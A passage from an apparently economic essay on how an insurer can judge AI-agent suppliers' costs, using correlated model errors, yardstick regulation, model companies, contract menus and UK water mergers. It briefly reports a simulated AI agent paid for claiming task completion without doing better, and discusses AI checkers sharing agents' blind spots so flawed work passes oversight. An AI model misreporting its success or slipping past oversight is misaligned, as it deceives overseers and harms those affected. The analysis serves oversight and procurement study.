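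In the same study, the more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 130 models. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the paper subtracted the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. It also compared only models from different developers, and the mistakes still became more alike as the models improved.

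Shared errors also appear in specialised work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. An insurer that polled 15 AI agents would often receive a correct answer without knowing which one it was.

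Looking at models only in pairs may understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted about 2%. On those 17 problems, an insurer that hired every supplier would still have had no correct answer to check the others against. The result comes from a preprint by a single author at a company, and with so few problems the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

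Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, including one where all 37 chose the same answer. Flaws in the test caused at least some of that agreement. Some of Chen's 17 problems may have the same explanation.

Shared bad luck can also be mistaken for a shared fault. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the outcomes of 568 questions and found that their errors were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But any two forecasters who rely on the same public information will both be wrong when something surprising happens. Two that gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. The models had probably also seen some of the outcomes in training.

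These problems seem unlikely to explain all the agreement across so many models and subjects. But the studies count wrong answers on tests, and an agent can waste money without getting an answer wrong, for instance by reading each file four times. The studies therefore make shared agency loss more plausible, but they don't show how large it is in pounds.

### Different developers and different training

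Hiring suppliers whose agents come from different developers seems to help only a little. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points on one set of questions and 7 on the other. Company names can also be a poor guide to how similar two models are. A model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, chose the same answer on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

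Models that work differently may fail differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses file compression to look for such differences in text from 38 models. If two models' answers compress together into a file hardly larger than either would alone, the answers share many patterns. Tieman and Markou corrected for how often each model used particular characters, then tested whether models with fewer shared patterns also made fewer of the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests.

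The most similar pairs did fail together more often than the most different pairs, scoring 0.167 against 0.086 on a scale where zero means no more shared failure than chance. Comparing the meaning of the answers was much less useful, since the most similar pairs scored 0.141 and the most different 0.139. An insurer therefore shouldn't assume that two agents are independent because they seem to say different things. The association was modest, and even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance. The study tested models on their own, whereas a supplier adds its own instructions and software tools, which could make its agents' mistakes more or less like a rival's.

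Choosing a very different agent also has a drawback, because the gap d, which was close to zero for copies, becomes unknown again. An insurer with several AI suppliers might therefore want both kinds of comparator, a near-copy to measure u precisely and a very different unit to estimate m roughly.

If the most accurate agents tend to make the same mistakes, the insurer may have to use a less accurate agent to get a comparator that makes different ones. It could limit the extra errors by giving that agent only a small random sample of claims.

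### What rivalry between suppliers disciplines

The insurer could look at the market price instead of examining anyone's costs. If many suppliers compete for claims work, none can charge much more than the others for long.

This works well against excess profit. Suppose that £8 of the £20 in shared waste is profit and £12 pays for steps that no supplier realises are unnecessary. Rivals can undercut one another until the price falls from £120 to about £112, but they can't compete away the remaining £12 until somebody discovers it. A new supplier with a better method could then charge £111 and take the business. The market price is therefore a more useful benchmark where new suppliers can enter easily and work in new ways.

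The three suppliers may also rent the same language model. If its developer charges £10 a claim more than it needs to, that £10 is in every supplier's bill. Competition between the suppliers gives the developer no reason to cut its price unless they can switch to another model.

Rivalry can also improve quality that the insurer can check, such as how quickly the agents settle a claim. Tangerås (2009), in *Yardstick Competition and Quality*, studied two regulated firms whose quality a regulator could verify. The regulator could apply yardstick competition by basing payments on the difference between the firms' costs and on their quality. An insurer could similarly pay more to suppliers whose decisions survive an appeal.

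If the insurer can't verify quality, paying for it may achieve nothing. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) simulated an AI agent that received a bonus whenever it claimed to have completed a task. The agent's true success rate was 54.7% with the bonus and 54.4% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The bonuses turned the principal's net gain of 5,269 into a loss of 3,166, in the simulation's units. These results depend on the designers' assumptions about agents, but the same thing could happen if suppliers competed on self-reported success rates.

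Some failures stay hidden however many suppliers compete. Suppose every supplier's agents wrongly refuse the same kind of valid claim, and most of the people they refuse give up without appealing. Each supplier's refusal and complaint rates will then look normal beside its rivals'. If the insurer moves its business to the cheapest supplier, valid claims of that kind will still go unpaid.

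## Can AI work be judged without a comparator?

An insurer that has lost its human-run comparators and doubts the AI-run ones can still examine an AI supplier in isolation. It could check the supplier's results, calculate what the work should have cost, or offer a choice of contracts and learn from which one the supplier picks.

### Checking the result

Suppose the insurer orders a program that flags garage invoices charging twice for the same repair. It tests the program on 500 invoices with known answers, and the program gets all of them right. The supplier charges £30,000. Its AI agents could have produced the same program for £10,000, but they needlessly rewrote it from scratch twice. The £10,000 version would also have passed all 500 tests, so the insurer can't detect the wasted £20,000 from the test results.

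Tests are better suited to checking whether the program works. In the theoretical paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) point out that people can often check work they could not have done or even fully understood. They call this easy verification and give mathematical proofs as an example. They call verification "shaky" when people accept work long before they can know whether it is sound. Chemists could make thalidomide before anyone could verify its long-term side effects. Similarly, code can pass every functional test while relying on a component with a hidden security flaw.

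So tests may leave some doubt even about correctness. A proof can remove that doubt for whatever it covers. But tests and proofs usually don't settle whether someone could have done the work better or for less, because that depends on all the other ways of doing it, including ones nobody has thought of. Finding a cheaper way proves there was waste, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that there wasn't any.

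Nobody has proved the minimum amount of work needed to settle an insurance claim, though mathematicians can occasionally prove such a minimum for other tasks. For example, sorting five numbers by comparing two at a time takes at least seven comparisons in the worst case, because the numbers can be in 120 different orders and six yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 64.

The insurer could ask for the agents' logs as well as their results. If an agent read every file four times, the logs would show it. But the supplier might say that the repeated readings catch mistakes. To judge that claim, the insurer would need to know how many readings the job requires.

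### Model companies in Sweden and Chile

Some regulators have tried to answer this kind of question by designing an efficient company on paper and comparing the real one with it. Sweden's regulator did this separately for each electricity distribution company for the years 2003 to 2007, using the Network Performance Assessment Model.

*Reference Models and Incentive Regulation of Electricity Distribution Networks* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2007) and *Cost benchmarking in energy regulation in European countries*, a survey by the German research institute WIK, describe how it worked. The regulator collected every customer's location and their energy and power use. Software then designed a network to supply them, as if someone were building it all at once with standard modern equipment. The software also simulated breakdowns and added spare equipment wherever this would reduce customers' losses from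 power cuts by more than the equipment cost.

The regulator priced the equipment from an industry catalogue. It added the costs of operation, administration, energy lost in the wires and capital, and deducted an amount for the power cuts that customers had actually suffered. It then divided the real company's costs by the model's. A company with a ratio above 1.3 in the first year, or 1.2 in later years, could face a detailed investigation. If the model network cost 100 million kronor and the real one 125 million, the ratio of 1.25 could have led to an investigation in the second year but not in the first.

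The catalogue came from a voluntary collaboration among the distribution companies, so Jamasb and Pollitt doubted that it could remain an independent source. If all the companies overpaid for transformers, the catalogue could include the same waste. The model also calculated many of its costs from customer density, using a formula with five fixed constants. Jamasb and Pollitt considered this a strong assumption that needed evidence.

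The companies objected that the model left out their history. A company might still be paying for lines it had built to a district where demand later fell, but the model network served only present customers. Critics also said the model was not robust enough to be objective. Several companies went to court, and WIK notes that Swedish appeals of this kind could take up to 12 years. In late 2008 the two sides reached a settlement covering 2003 to 2007, and in January 2009 the regulator formally abandoned the model.

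The companies seem to have been at least partly right. In *The effects of average norm model regulation*, Jamasb and Söderberg analysed data on 138 network concession holders from 2000 to 2007 and found that the models did not represent the real networks adequately. They also found that companies that did better than their models tended to behave opportunistically. The threshold made this possible, since a company with a ratio of 0.9 could become a third more expensive before reaching 1.2.

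Sweden kept part of the approach. Under the rules that began in 2012, the regulator set standard prices for about 650 kinds of network component and used them to value the companies' assets, but it no longer designed an ideal network.

Chile has relied on model companies for much longer. Bustos and Galetovic's *Regulación por empresa eficiente* defines the efficient firm as one that produces the quantity demanded at the lowest technically possible cost. As Rudnick's *Incentive Price Regulation Stimulates Efficiency in Electricity Distribution in Latin America* explains, the regulator sets prices to cover that firm's costs, so a real company earns a normal return only if it matches the model. To keep the task manageable, Chile sorted its 36 electricity distributors into six groups and designed one model company for each group.

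Bustos and Galetovic argue that the method wrongly assumes the regulator can cost an efficient firm without information from the real one. But they would rather improve its procedures than replace it with a price cap, because setting the cap would also require a lot of information that only the firm has. More recently, ISCI's *Recomendaciones Regulatorias para la Distribución Eléctrica en Chile* recommended a "brownfield" model company, which starts from the existing network instead of designing one from scratch. In March 2026 a government-appointed committee concluded that the model-company design needed adjusting to accommodate new technologies (Strategic Energy, 2026).

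Even a carefully designed model company may not be efficient. Jamasb and Pollitt cite Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell (1999), who found that Spain's real electricity distributors were more efficient in operation and maintenance than the theoretical ones. They also argue that anyone able to design a perfect model of a network should be able to run the network efficiently. But they think model companies can be justified where data on real firms are missing or very poor. An insurer with no usable comparators is in that position.

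### A model company for AI agents

For insurance claims, the equivalent would be a list of the steps efficient AI agents would take, with a cost for each. This is an inference from the electricity cases, and the figures are invented.

| Step | Cost per claim |
|---|---|
| Read the file and check the policy | £6 |
| Value the damage | £16 |
| Contact the claimant and the garage | £10 |
| Have a person review doubtful cases | £12 |
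| Overheads and return on capital | £6 |
| Total | £50 |

If the supplier charges £90, it appears from the list to be overcharging by £40. The supplier replies that its agents have to value the damage three times to get a reliable figure. If that is true, the efficient cost rises by £32 to £82, and only £8 remains unexplained. The insurer needs to know how often a single valuation is wrong, and whether a different language model would get it right first time. It would probably have to settle some claims with AI agents to find out.

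Former claims handlers could list the steps and recognise a good settlement, but they wouldn't know how many attempts an AI agent needs. The supplier's engineers would know, but they have the same conflict of interest as the companies behind the Swedish catalogue. Independent engineers could run their own agents on a sample of claims, but that would in effect give the insurer a second AI-run unit, which might waste money in the same way as the first. If the engineers asked AI agents to write the list of steps, the agents might also copy unnecessary steps into it. Published prices for computing would help, although they include whatever profit the computing company makes.

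The best builders would understand both claims and AI agents, and could experiment with each step instead of accepting the agents' usual method. They might do this well for a simple job such as converting documents between formats. For complicated claims, they would need to know nearly as much as the supplier.

They would also have to keep revising the list, or the £50 would soon be too high. Fuentes and Saavedra (2007), in *Problemas de Implementación de la Empresa Eficiente*, discuss obsolescence as one of three main problems with how Chile's method treats investment. They propose adding new technology to the model company only after an assessment of whether society would benefit, because including it gives the real company the right incentives. If the insurer updated its list every time a cheaper language model appeared, a supplier might never recover what it had spent on the previous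 one.

A supplier would have good reason to dispute the list, and nobody else would have much reason to defend it. Jamasb and Pollitt note that when regulators compare real companies with one another, a concession to one affects the rest. When each company is compared with its own model instead, one company can negotiate an easier model at no loss to the others.

### A menu of contracts

The insurer might be able to learn the supplier's costs by offering it a choice of contracts. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed this approach in *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993). In their theory, a regulator that can't tell how much of a firm's spending was avoidable offers the firm several contracts, designed so that efficient and inefficient firms will prefer different ones.

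Suppose a supplier has either a low-cost system that settles claims for £70 each or a high-cost system that settles them for £90. The insurer can audit these costs but doesn't know which system the supplier has. Either kind of supplier can save £10 a claim with engineering work that costs it £2.50 a claim, and another £10 with work that costs a further £7.50. The insurer can't see this work. With both improvements, the full cost per claim, including the engineering work, is £60 for the low-cost supplier and £80 for the high-cost one.

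The insurer offers two contracts:

- a fixed price of £70 a claim, or
- £42.50 a claim plus half of the audited cost.

Under the fixed price, the supplier keeps everything it saves, so it makes both improvements. Under cost sharing, it keeps only half, or £5 of each £10 saving. It therefore still makes the first improvement, which costs £2.50, but not the second, which costs £7.50.

| Supplier's profit per claim | Fixed price | Cost sharing |
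|---|---|---|
| Low-cost supplier | £10 | £10 |
| High-cost supplier | −£10 | £0 |

If the insurer adds a penny to the fixed price, the low-cost supplier will choose the fixed price and the high-cost supplier will choose cost sharing, so the insurer learns which kind of supplier it has without any comparator.

The insurer has to pay for this information. The low-cost supplier could do the work for £60 but gets £70. Economists call the extra £10 an information rent. If the insurer cut the fixed price to £60, the low-cost supplier would choose cost sharing and still make £10. The insurer could remove the rent by replacing cost sharing with full reimbursement, which gives neither supplier a profit. The low-cost supplier would then accept a fixed price of £60. But a high-cost supplier would have no reason to save anything, and the insurer would pay it £90 a claim instead of £82.50.

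The best menu depends on how likely the insurer thinks each kind of supplier is. The table shows the average payment per claim under three arrangements.

| Chance that the supplier is low-cost | £70 fixed or cost sharing | £60 fixed or full reimbursement | £80 fixed for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | £81.25 | £87.00 | £80.00 |
| One in three | £78.33 | £80.00 | £80.00 |
| Two in three | £74.17 | £70.00 | £80.00 |

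The insurer therefore needs a prior belief about costs, and comparators are a natural source of one. The costs it considers possible must also include the supplier's actual cost. If a new system lets a supplier settle claims for a full cost of £40, that supplier will also take the £70 fixed price. It will make £30 a claim, while the insurer assumes it makes £10. AI costs can fall quickly, so insurers are likely to make this mistake often.

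The menu also works only if whoever chooses the contract responds to payment and knows its own costs. An AI supplier responds to payment, but it may not know its costs. If its agents take unnecessary steps that it hasn't discovered, the supplier will believe it has a high-cost system and choose cost sharing, and the insurer will pay for part of the waste. A supplier that knows its costs may still hide them because of the ratchet effect.

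### The cost of automating and the cost of checking

The insurer needs knowledgeable people to check results, design a model company or form a prior belief about costs. Catalini and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that such people will become scarce as AI agents do more of the work.

In the simplified version of their model, tasks range in difficulty from i = 0 to i = 1, and

cost to automate = i / K
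cost to check = w × t / S.

K combines computing power with the knowledge available to AI systems, and w is the human wage. t is the time before a mistake becomes apparent, and S is the stock of human experience. Firms use AI agents when automating costs less than w, and can afford to check the work when checking costs less than a budget B.

Suppose AI agents are cheaper than people on 40% of tasks. Doubling K raises this to 80% but doesn't make checking cheaper. People can afford to check a task only if t is less than B × S / w. If the limit is ten months, they can check the repair of a dented bumper, because the customer will soon complain about a mistake, but not an injury claim whose outcome takes years to become clear. More computing power therefore moves many tasks into what Catalini and colleagues call the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms can afford to automate the work but not to check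 it.

The limit on checking may also fall. People gain experience by doing routine work or by practising in simulations, and it fades at a rate d. It eventually settles at

S = (time on routine work + time on simulated practice) / d.

Suppose people used to spend 40% of their time on routine work, and AI agents reduce this to 10%. Without simulated practice, experience eventually falls by three quarters, and the ten-month limit falls to two and a half months. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop", because the lost work trained future experts. In the fuller version of the model, education can't make up for lost practice, because people need both. As support, Catalini and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. This finding is evidence of fewer junior jobs, but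 it doesn't measure later expertise.

Experts also speed up their own replacement. When a claims expert corrects an AI agent, the correction can become training data for the next agent. A single expert gains little by refusing, because another will probably make the same correction for the money. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse".

Firms will be tempted to have AI systems do the checking, since the cost falls as computing power grows. More work will then appear to have been checked. But if the checker has the same blind spots as the agent, it will approve the agent's mistakes. The model represents this with alignment, a number from 0 to 1 for how closely AI agents do what people intend. It settles at

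alignment = human oversight / (human oversight + drift),

where drift grows with the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can check. If oversight is 0.2 and drift is 0.05, alignment is 0.8. Catalini and colleagues assume that AI checking multiplies drift by a large penalty. With a penalty of 5, alignment falls to about 0.44.

The result depends on that penalty. If AI checking closed nine tenths of the gap, drift would be half as large as before even with a penalty of 5, and alignment would rise to about 0.89. Catalini and colleagues don't measure the penalty. Studies of language models' shared errors suggest that it exists but don't show how large it is.

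The harm depends on the amount of AI work, the share that nobody has reliably checked, and how far the agents have drifted:

harm = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share checked) × amount of AI work.

If 60% of 1,000 units of AI work is checked and alignment is 0.8, the harm is 80 units. Catalini and colleagues call this harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the bad work looks like good work at first and much of the damage falls on people outside the firm that used the agents.

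The model is theoretical, and its main quantities are not estimated from data. It takes wages, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given. It also assumes that the amount of routine work people do falls, or at least doesn't rise, as AI agents become able to do it. The extensions, including the effects on wages, are only sketched. In practice, a shortage of experts would raise their pay, which might persuade more people to train. But higher pay also makes checking more expensive, and in one extension pay rises so quickly that the most experienced people become the most expensive way to check a task.

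The model also does not measure agency loss separately. Suppose an AI agent settles an insurance claim correctly, but at three times the necessary cost. The claim would count as safely automated, provided that settling it this way cost less than the human wage and someone could afford to check the work. The insurer could therefore be overcharged even if society solved the checking problem in the model.

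Catalini and colleagues suggest several ways to help checking keep up. Better records of what AI agents do would reveal mistakes sooner. Making firms liable for the harm would give them a reason to spend more on checking. Simulated practice could replace some of the experience that junior workers used to get from routine work. For instance, an insurer could have trainees settle old claims whose outcomes it already knows. But Catalini and colleagues accept that simulation can only bring people up to the limits of current knowledge, because AI agents could do any task that people can simulate perfectly. Trainees who practised on old claims would be least prepared for new kinds of claim, for which the insurer would also have no past figures.

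## Is it worth keeping a human-run unit as a comparator?

An insurer deciding whether to close its last human claims team has to weigh how much more the team costs than AI agents doing the same work against what the insurer would lose by knowing less about its AI supplier. The extra cost is fairly easy to calculate. There seem to be no estimates of the loss for AI agents, but British regulators have estimated something similar, the loss from having one fewer water company to compare when two merge.

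### How the law protects comparators

When two supermarkets merge, a competition authority asks whether shoppers will have less choice. Households in England and Wales can't choose their water company, so the test for water mergers is whether Ofwat will find it harder to compare companies. Lawyers call this harm "prejudice". Ofwat says these rules apply when each of the merging companies has a turnover above £10 million. The CMA must then carry out an in-depth investigation unless it finds that prejudice is unlikely, that benefits to customers outweigh it, or that promises from the companies would deal with it.

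In its opinion on a 2024 merger, Ofwat describes comparing companies not just to set prices, but also to set targets for leaks and supply interruptions, judge business plans and decide when to intervene. For instance, a thaw in early 2018 left more than 200,000 customers without water for over four hours. Every company could blame the weather, but some had prepared well, and Ofwat required audited improvement plans from four that hadn't.

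According to Ofwat, having more companies helps its statistical models estimate more accurately how things like geography affect costs, and makes it more likely that a few companies will do very well, which gives Ofwat a demanding standard for the others.

Since 2023 a similar law has covered energy networks in Great Britain, but the prejudice must be "substantial". The CMA's *Completed Acquisition by Iberdrola, S.A* (2025) cleared a merger between two owners of local electricity networks, largely because the owners would still report about 95% of their costs separately for each network. Only head-office costs would come from five groups of companies instead of six. Ofgem also considers whether a merger would reduce the variety in how companies are managed. That question would matter a great deal if the companies all used similar AI agents.

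### Bournemouth Water

In April 2015 Pennon, the owner of South West Water, bought Bournemouth Water, which cut the number of water companies from 18 to 17. Ofwat (2015) tried to estimate the cost of losing a comparator. The CMA's *Pennon Group and Bournemouth Water* (2015) gives mostly lower figures.

| What the merger would weaken | Ofwat's estimate of the harm | CMA's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for wholesale costs | £43 million by 2025 | About £9 million over 25 years, or possibly nothing |
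| Targets for service | £8 million to £66 million by 2025 | £15 million to £23 million over five years |
| Penalties for poor customer service | About £10 million by 2025 | £2.8 million over eight years |

A merger can weaken a cost benchmark. Suppose a regulator holds every company to the cost of the second cheapest. The three cheapest companies have costs of £80, £82 and £90, so the target is £82. If the first two merge and report a single cost of £81, the second cheapest is now the company at £90. The target rises by £8, even though no company has become less efficient.

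Ofwat's benchmark was the company a quarter of the way down the efficiency ranking. In 2014 Bournemouth Water came first and South West Water second. When the CMA reran the 2014 figures with the two combined, the industry's efficiency target became about 0.65 percentage points easier.

But Ofwat had already set prices up to 2020, so the merger could do harm only after that. Ofwat and the CMA therefore disagreed about where the two companies would rank in future. Ofwat relied on how companies had moved up and down the ranking in the past. The CMA gave more weight to the companies' business plans, partly because of evidence that Bournemouth Water would drop out of the top quarter under one of Ofwat's own models. If it did, losing it would hardly change the benchmark. The £9 million estimate starts from the ranking in the business plans and allows for the chance that companies would move from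 there. Using the business plans alone, the CMA found no harm. It thought the true figure was probably between these two estimates.

On service targets, the CMA's estimate falls inside Ofwat's range, so the two bodies disagreed mainly about whether the harm was large enough to matter. The CMA pointed out that the two companies would keep reporting service separately until 2020. It also thought interruptions and complaints about water quality depended partly on local pipes and local managers, which the merger would not immediately change. Ofwat was less sure that the figures would stay independent once the companies were run together.

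The CMA also estimated that the error band around the total cost estimate from Ofwat's models would widen from 4.90% to 5.08%, or by about £350,000 a year for an average company. The CMA warned against treating the increase as a cost to customers, because the extra error could make an allowance too low as easily as too high. However, a company has a reason to challenge only the errors that hurt it. Ofwat said that less precise models might make it more likely to give in to such challenges, but the CMA thought the change was too small to have that effect.

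The CMA concluded that the harms did not amount to prejudice, even taken together, and cleared the merger. Ofwat had not opposed the merger, but had wanted Pennon to make up for the loss. Because the CMA found no prejudice, it had no power to consider that.

### SES Water and the later rules

Pennon bought another company, SES Water, in January 2024. Pennon's consultants, Oxera, estimated that losing any one of the 17 companies would raise the standard error of Ofwat's models by between 0% and 5% (Ofwat published only the range). Oxera also tested the effect of merging SES into South West Water and found that some of the models became more precise.

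This happened because SES had been highly inefficient, so its costs were far above the models' predictions. Removing an unusual company makes the rest look more alike. Ofwat objected that the average also hid losses of precision for particular companies. It checked each company's figure in each model and found that between 50% and 60% of the figures had become less precise.

If the AI-run units share some waste, a human-run unit may be the only one without it, and the insurer needs to know how much that unit differs from the others. But because the human-run unit would be unusual, a model would probably fit better without it, and the insurer might conclude that it was adding only noise.

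Oxera also argued that the merger would make the cost benchmark tougher and so help customers. Ofwat replied that a merged company provides no new evidence about how efficient a water company can be. If a company with costs of £120 merges with one at £100, the average cost across the remaining companies may fall even though nobody has found a cheaper way to supply water.

The CMA's *Completed Acquisition by Pennon Group Plc of Sumisho Osaka Gas Water UK* (2024) found a realistic prospect of prejudice to the precision of the models and to Ofwat's ability to set targets. The CMA had earlier reviewed Pennon's 2021 merger with Bristol Water and thought that the effect on the models' statistics would be limited, but that losing a high or low performer might still harm the industry's cost allowance.

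This time Pennon could avoid a longer investigation by making promises. According to *Our response to CMA’s consultation*, by CCW, the body that represents water customers, the CMA proposed that Pennon share savings from the merger with customers by 2030 and give up an extra allowance for small companies' financing costs. Ofwat would continue to get separate cost and performance figures for SES. CCW supported this and gave leakage as an example of a comparison that would otherwise be lost. In 2022–23 SES leaked 76.2 litres per property per day, while South West Water leaked 103.

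Separate reporting is a cheap remedy, since the company only has to keep two sets of figures, but it can't make the figures independent. Pennon now decides how both companies operate, and may reasonably give them the same software, suppliers and working practices. Similarly, if an insurer's AI supplier also ran the human claims team, the insurer could insist on separate accounts and still find the two bills less useful to compare than before.

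Ofwat revised its method for assessing water mergers in April 2025. Oxera's *Water mergers* reports that Ofwat now uses four criteria instead of seven, beginning with its ability to set efficient cost allowances and appropriate levels of service. None of the four has a preset weight. As an additional scenario, Ofwat will consider whether savings from the merger would offset some of the harm to its comparisons. Oxera, which has advised companies in most water mergers since 2002, had recommended that change.

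The government now wants to rely less on comparison. Defra's *A new vision for water* (2026), a white paper from the environment department, announced that the government would abolish Ofwat and create a single water regulator. It said the current system "relies too heavily on industry-wide benchmarking" and can miss individual companies' problems. Under the new system, benchmarking would remain an important tool, but a team of specialists would also get to know each company. Such a team might notice a decaying treatment works long before it affected a cost comparison. It would also work closely with the company it oversees. *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026), from the EFRA Committee of MPs, therefore called for safeguards against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. When the committee reported on 4 November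 2026, the government had not yet introduced the bill for these reforms.

### One comparator among many, and the last one

These estimates are a poor guide to the value of the last human-run unit, because Ofwat still had 17 companies after losing Bournemouth Water, and they all did the same work in broadly the same way.

If a benchmark is the average of n equally variable and independent companies, its error is proportional to 1/√n. Going from 18 companies to 17 therefore raises the error by

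√(18/17) − 1 ≈ 2.9%,

and going from 17 to 16 raises it by 3.1%, which is within Oxera's range. Going from two companies to one raises it by 41%. Losing the last company leaves no benchmark at all. Ofwat made a similar point in 2015, when it warned that the harm is not linear and would grow if further mergers followed.

The contrast is sharper when the main uncertainty is how much cheaper AI agents ought to be than people. In the earlier example, where the insurer's uncertainty about that gap is £25, one human team reduces its uncertainty about the AI supplier's overcharge from £30 to £20, and 18 such teams would reduce it to about £19.26. Losing one of the 18 would therefore raise the insurer's uncertainty by less than a penny per claim, while losing the last remaining team would raise it by £10.

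A test that only counted comparators would miss the loss of a unique one. Suppose an insurer could compare 17 AI-run claims units and one human team. If it closed the human team, 17 units would remain, and the loss would look much like that of Bournemouth Water. But the insurer would have lost its only human comparator, and the other 17 might all share the same faults. The water rules come closer to addressing this problem when the regulator uses them to assess whether a particular company has important differences, as Ofwat did in its 2015 analysis of Bournemouth Water.

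### In-house units as yardsticks

Some organisations have kept an in-house unit partly to judge outside suppliers. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933, is the best-known American example. Franklin Roosevelt wanted publicly owned power to serve as a yardstick for the prices of private electricity companies.

The private power companies complained that TVA's prices were an unfairly low yardstick. TVA had cheap public money and didn't pay the same taxes. Its dams also controlled floods and helped boats navigate the river, so the cost of its electricity depended on how much of each dam's cost it assigned to electricity. If a dam cost $100 million and TVA assigned $60 million of that to other purposes, its power would look far cheaper than power from an identical dam that a private company had to pay for in full. Neither way of dividing the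 cost is obviously wrong, because any one of these purposes would require most of the dam.

Private companies in the region cut their prices in the 1930s. But they also risked losing their customers to TVA, so the price cuts can't show how much the comparison itself achieved.

Phoenix, Arizona, combined comparison with competition more deliberately. From the late 1970s it invited private firms to bid against its own public works department for refuse collection in parts of the city. The department lost several early contests, changed how it worked and later won districts back. While both were collecting refuse, the city could compare their costs on similar streets. The department might bid too low and leave taxpayers to cover the loss, so the city's auditors examined its figures. Again, it is hard to separate the effects of comparison and competition. The department may have improved because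 it learned from the private firms' prices, or because its workers were afraid of losing their jobs.

US military repair depots are a weaker example than they first appear. Federal law requires the armed forces to keep some repair work in government hands and generally limits contractors to half of each service's depot maintenance budget, mainly so that people and equipment are ready in a war. These rules protect the government's ability to take work back, which is a different benefit from information about contractors' prices. If depots and contractors repair different equipment or count their overheads differently, a depot may be well worth keeping but of little help in judging whether a contractor charges too much.

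Manufacturers also sometimes make part of their supply of a component and buy the rest. Running its own production line gives a firm a good idea of what a supplier should charge, and the supplier's price gives it a check on the line. But the firm may have other reasons for the arrangement, such as keeping its own line busy all year and buying only when demand is high. The supplier then gets rushed, irregular orders, which ought to cost more.

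None of these cases isolates the value of the information, but they show how a comparison goes wrong when the in-house unit has cheaper funding, different work or someone else paying its overheads. A human claims team could have any of these advantages, or be at a disadvantage if the insurer charged it for a half-empty office.

### What a small unit costs

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims a year and its AI supplier charges £50 to handle each one, or £50,000 in total. If a human team handles 50 of them at a cost of £100 each, the insurer pays an extra £50 per claim, which adds £2,500, or 5%, to the bill. If the team costs £500 a claim, the extra is £450 per claim, which adds 45%. The insurer could reduce this to 4.5% by giving the team only five claims.

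The benchmark would then be much less accurate, because a few unusually hard or easy claims could distort it. If the standard deviation of the human cost of a claim is 40% of the average, the average of n randomly chosen claims has a standard error of

40% / √n.

| Claims settled by people, out of 1,000 | Added to the bill if people cost twice as much | Added if people cost ten times as much | Error in the human benchmark |
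|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 18% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 9% |
| 50 | 5% | 45% | 6% |
| 200 | 20% | 180% | 3% |

Cutting the sample to a tenth cuts the cost to a tenth but only roughly triples the error, so the smaller sample may be better value if the insurer is looking for gross overcharging. This error covers only chance differences in which claims the team gets. It doesn't include uncertainty about how much cheaper AI agents should be than people, which a larger sample won't reduce.

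Large insurers have an advantage because the error depends on how many claims people settle, while the percentage added to the insurer's bill depends on what share of its claims they settle. An insurer with 100,000 claims could have people settle 50 of them at £500 each and add only 0.45% to its bill, with the same accuracy as the small insurer that pays an extra 45%.

However, 50 claims a year wouldn't keep anyone in practice. Suppose a claims handler has to settle 400 a year to stay good at it. For the large insurer, one handler would add 0.4% to the bill at £100 a claim, or 3.6% at £500. For the small insurer, the same handler would add 40% or 360%. The benchmark's error would be 2% in each case, but only if the handler were typical of human claims handlers, since one person's habits could affect every claim. Employing two or three people would reduce that risk but cost more.

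What might the insurer gain? Suppose it thinks there is a one in four chance that 30% of its bill is waste, and that with a human benchmark it could recover half of any such waste. The expected saving is

0.25 × 30% × 50% = 3.75% of the bill.

The large insurer should then clearly keep a handler at £100 a claim, and would just about break even at £500. For the small insurer, a handler isn't worth keeping at either figure. These probabilities are invented, and an insurer with no benchmark would find them hard to estimate. The calculation also leaves out deterrence. A supplier that knows about the human team may never overcharge, and the team will then look useless even though it is preventing overcharging.

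Small insurers could share a human team. Ten insurers with 1,000 claims each could pay for one handler to settle 40 claims from each. If the handler cost £100 a claim, this would add 4% to each insurer's bill, which is close to the expected saving. At £500 a claim, it would still add 36%. The insurers would need similar claims, or a reliable way to correct for the differences.

Insurers might still fail to set up a shared human team, because an insurer that doesn't pay can benefit from the published results anyway. The water mergers had the same problem. Ofwat observed in 2015 that the savings from combining South West Water and Bournemouth Water would go to those two companies' customers, while the loss of a comparator would affect customers throughout England and Wales. A company that considers only its own savings will therefore agree to too many mergers. Similarly, an insurer that considers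 only its own costs may close a human team that other insurers were also using as a benchmark. This is a reason for an industry body or a regulator to pay for the team, but it doesn't show that the team is worth its total cost.

### How to run the unit

Even the cheapest human team is no use if the insurer can't trust the comparison, and most threats to the comparison come from how claims are assigned to the team. The insurer should assign them by lottery, before anyone has assessed their difficulty. If staff choose the claims, or the AI agents hand over whatever they can't settle, the team's costs will reflect a different kind of work.

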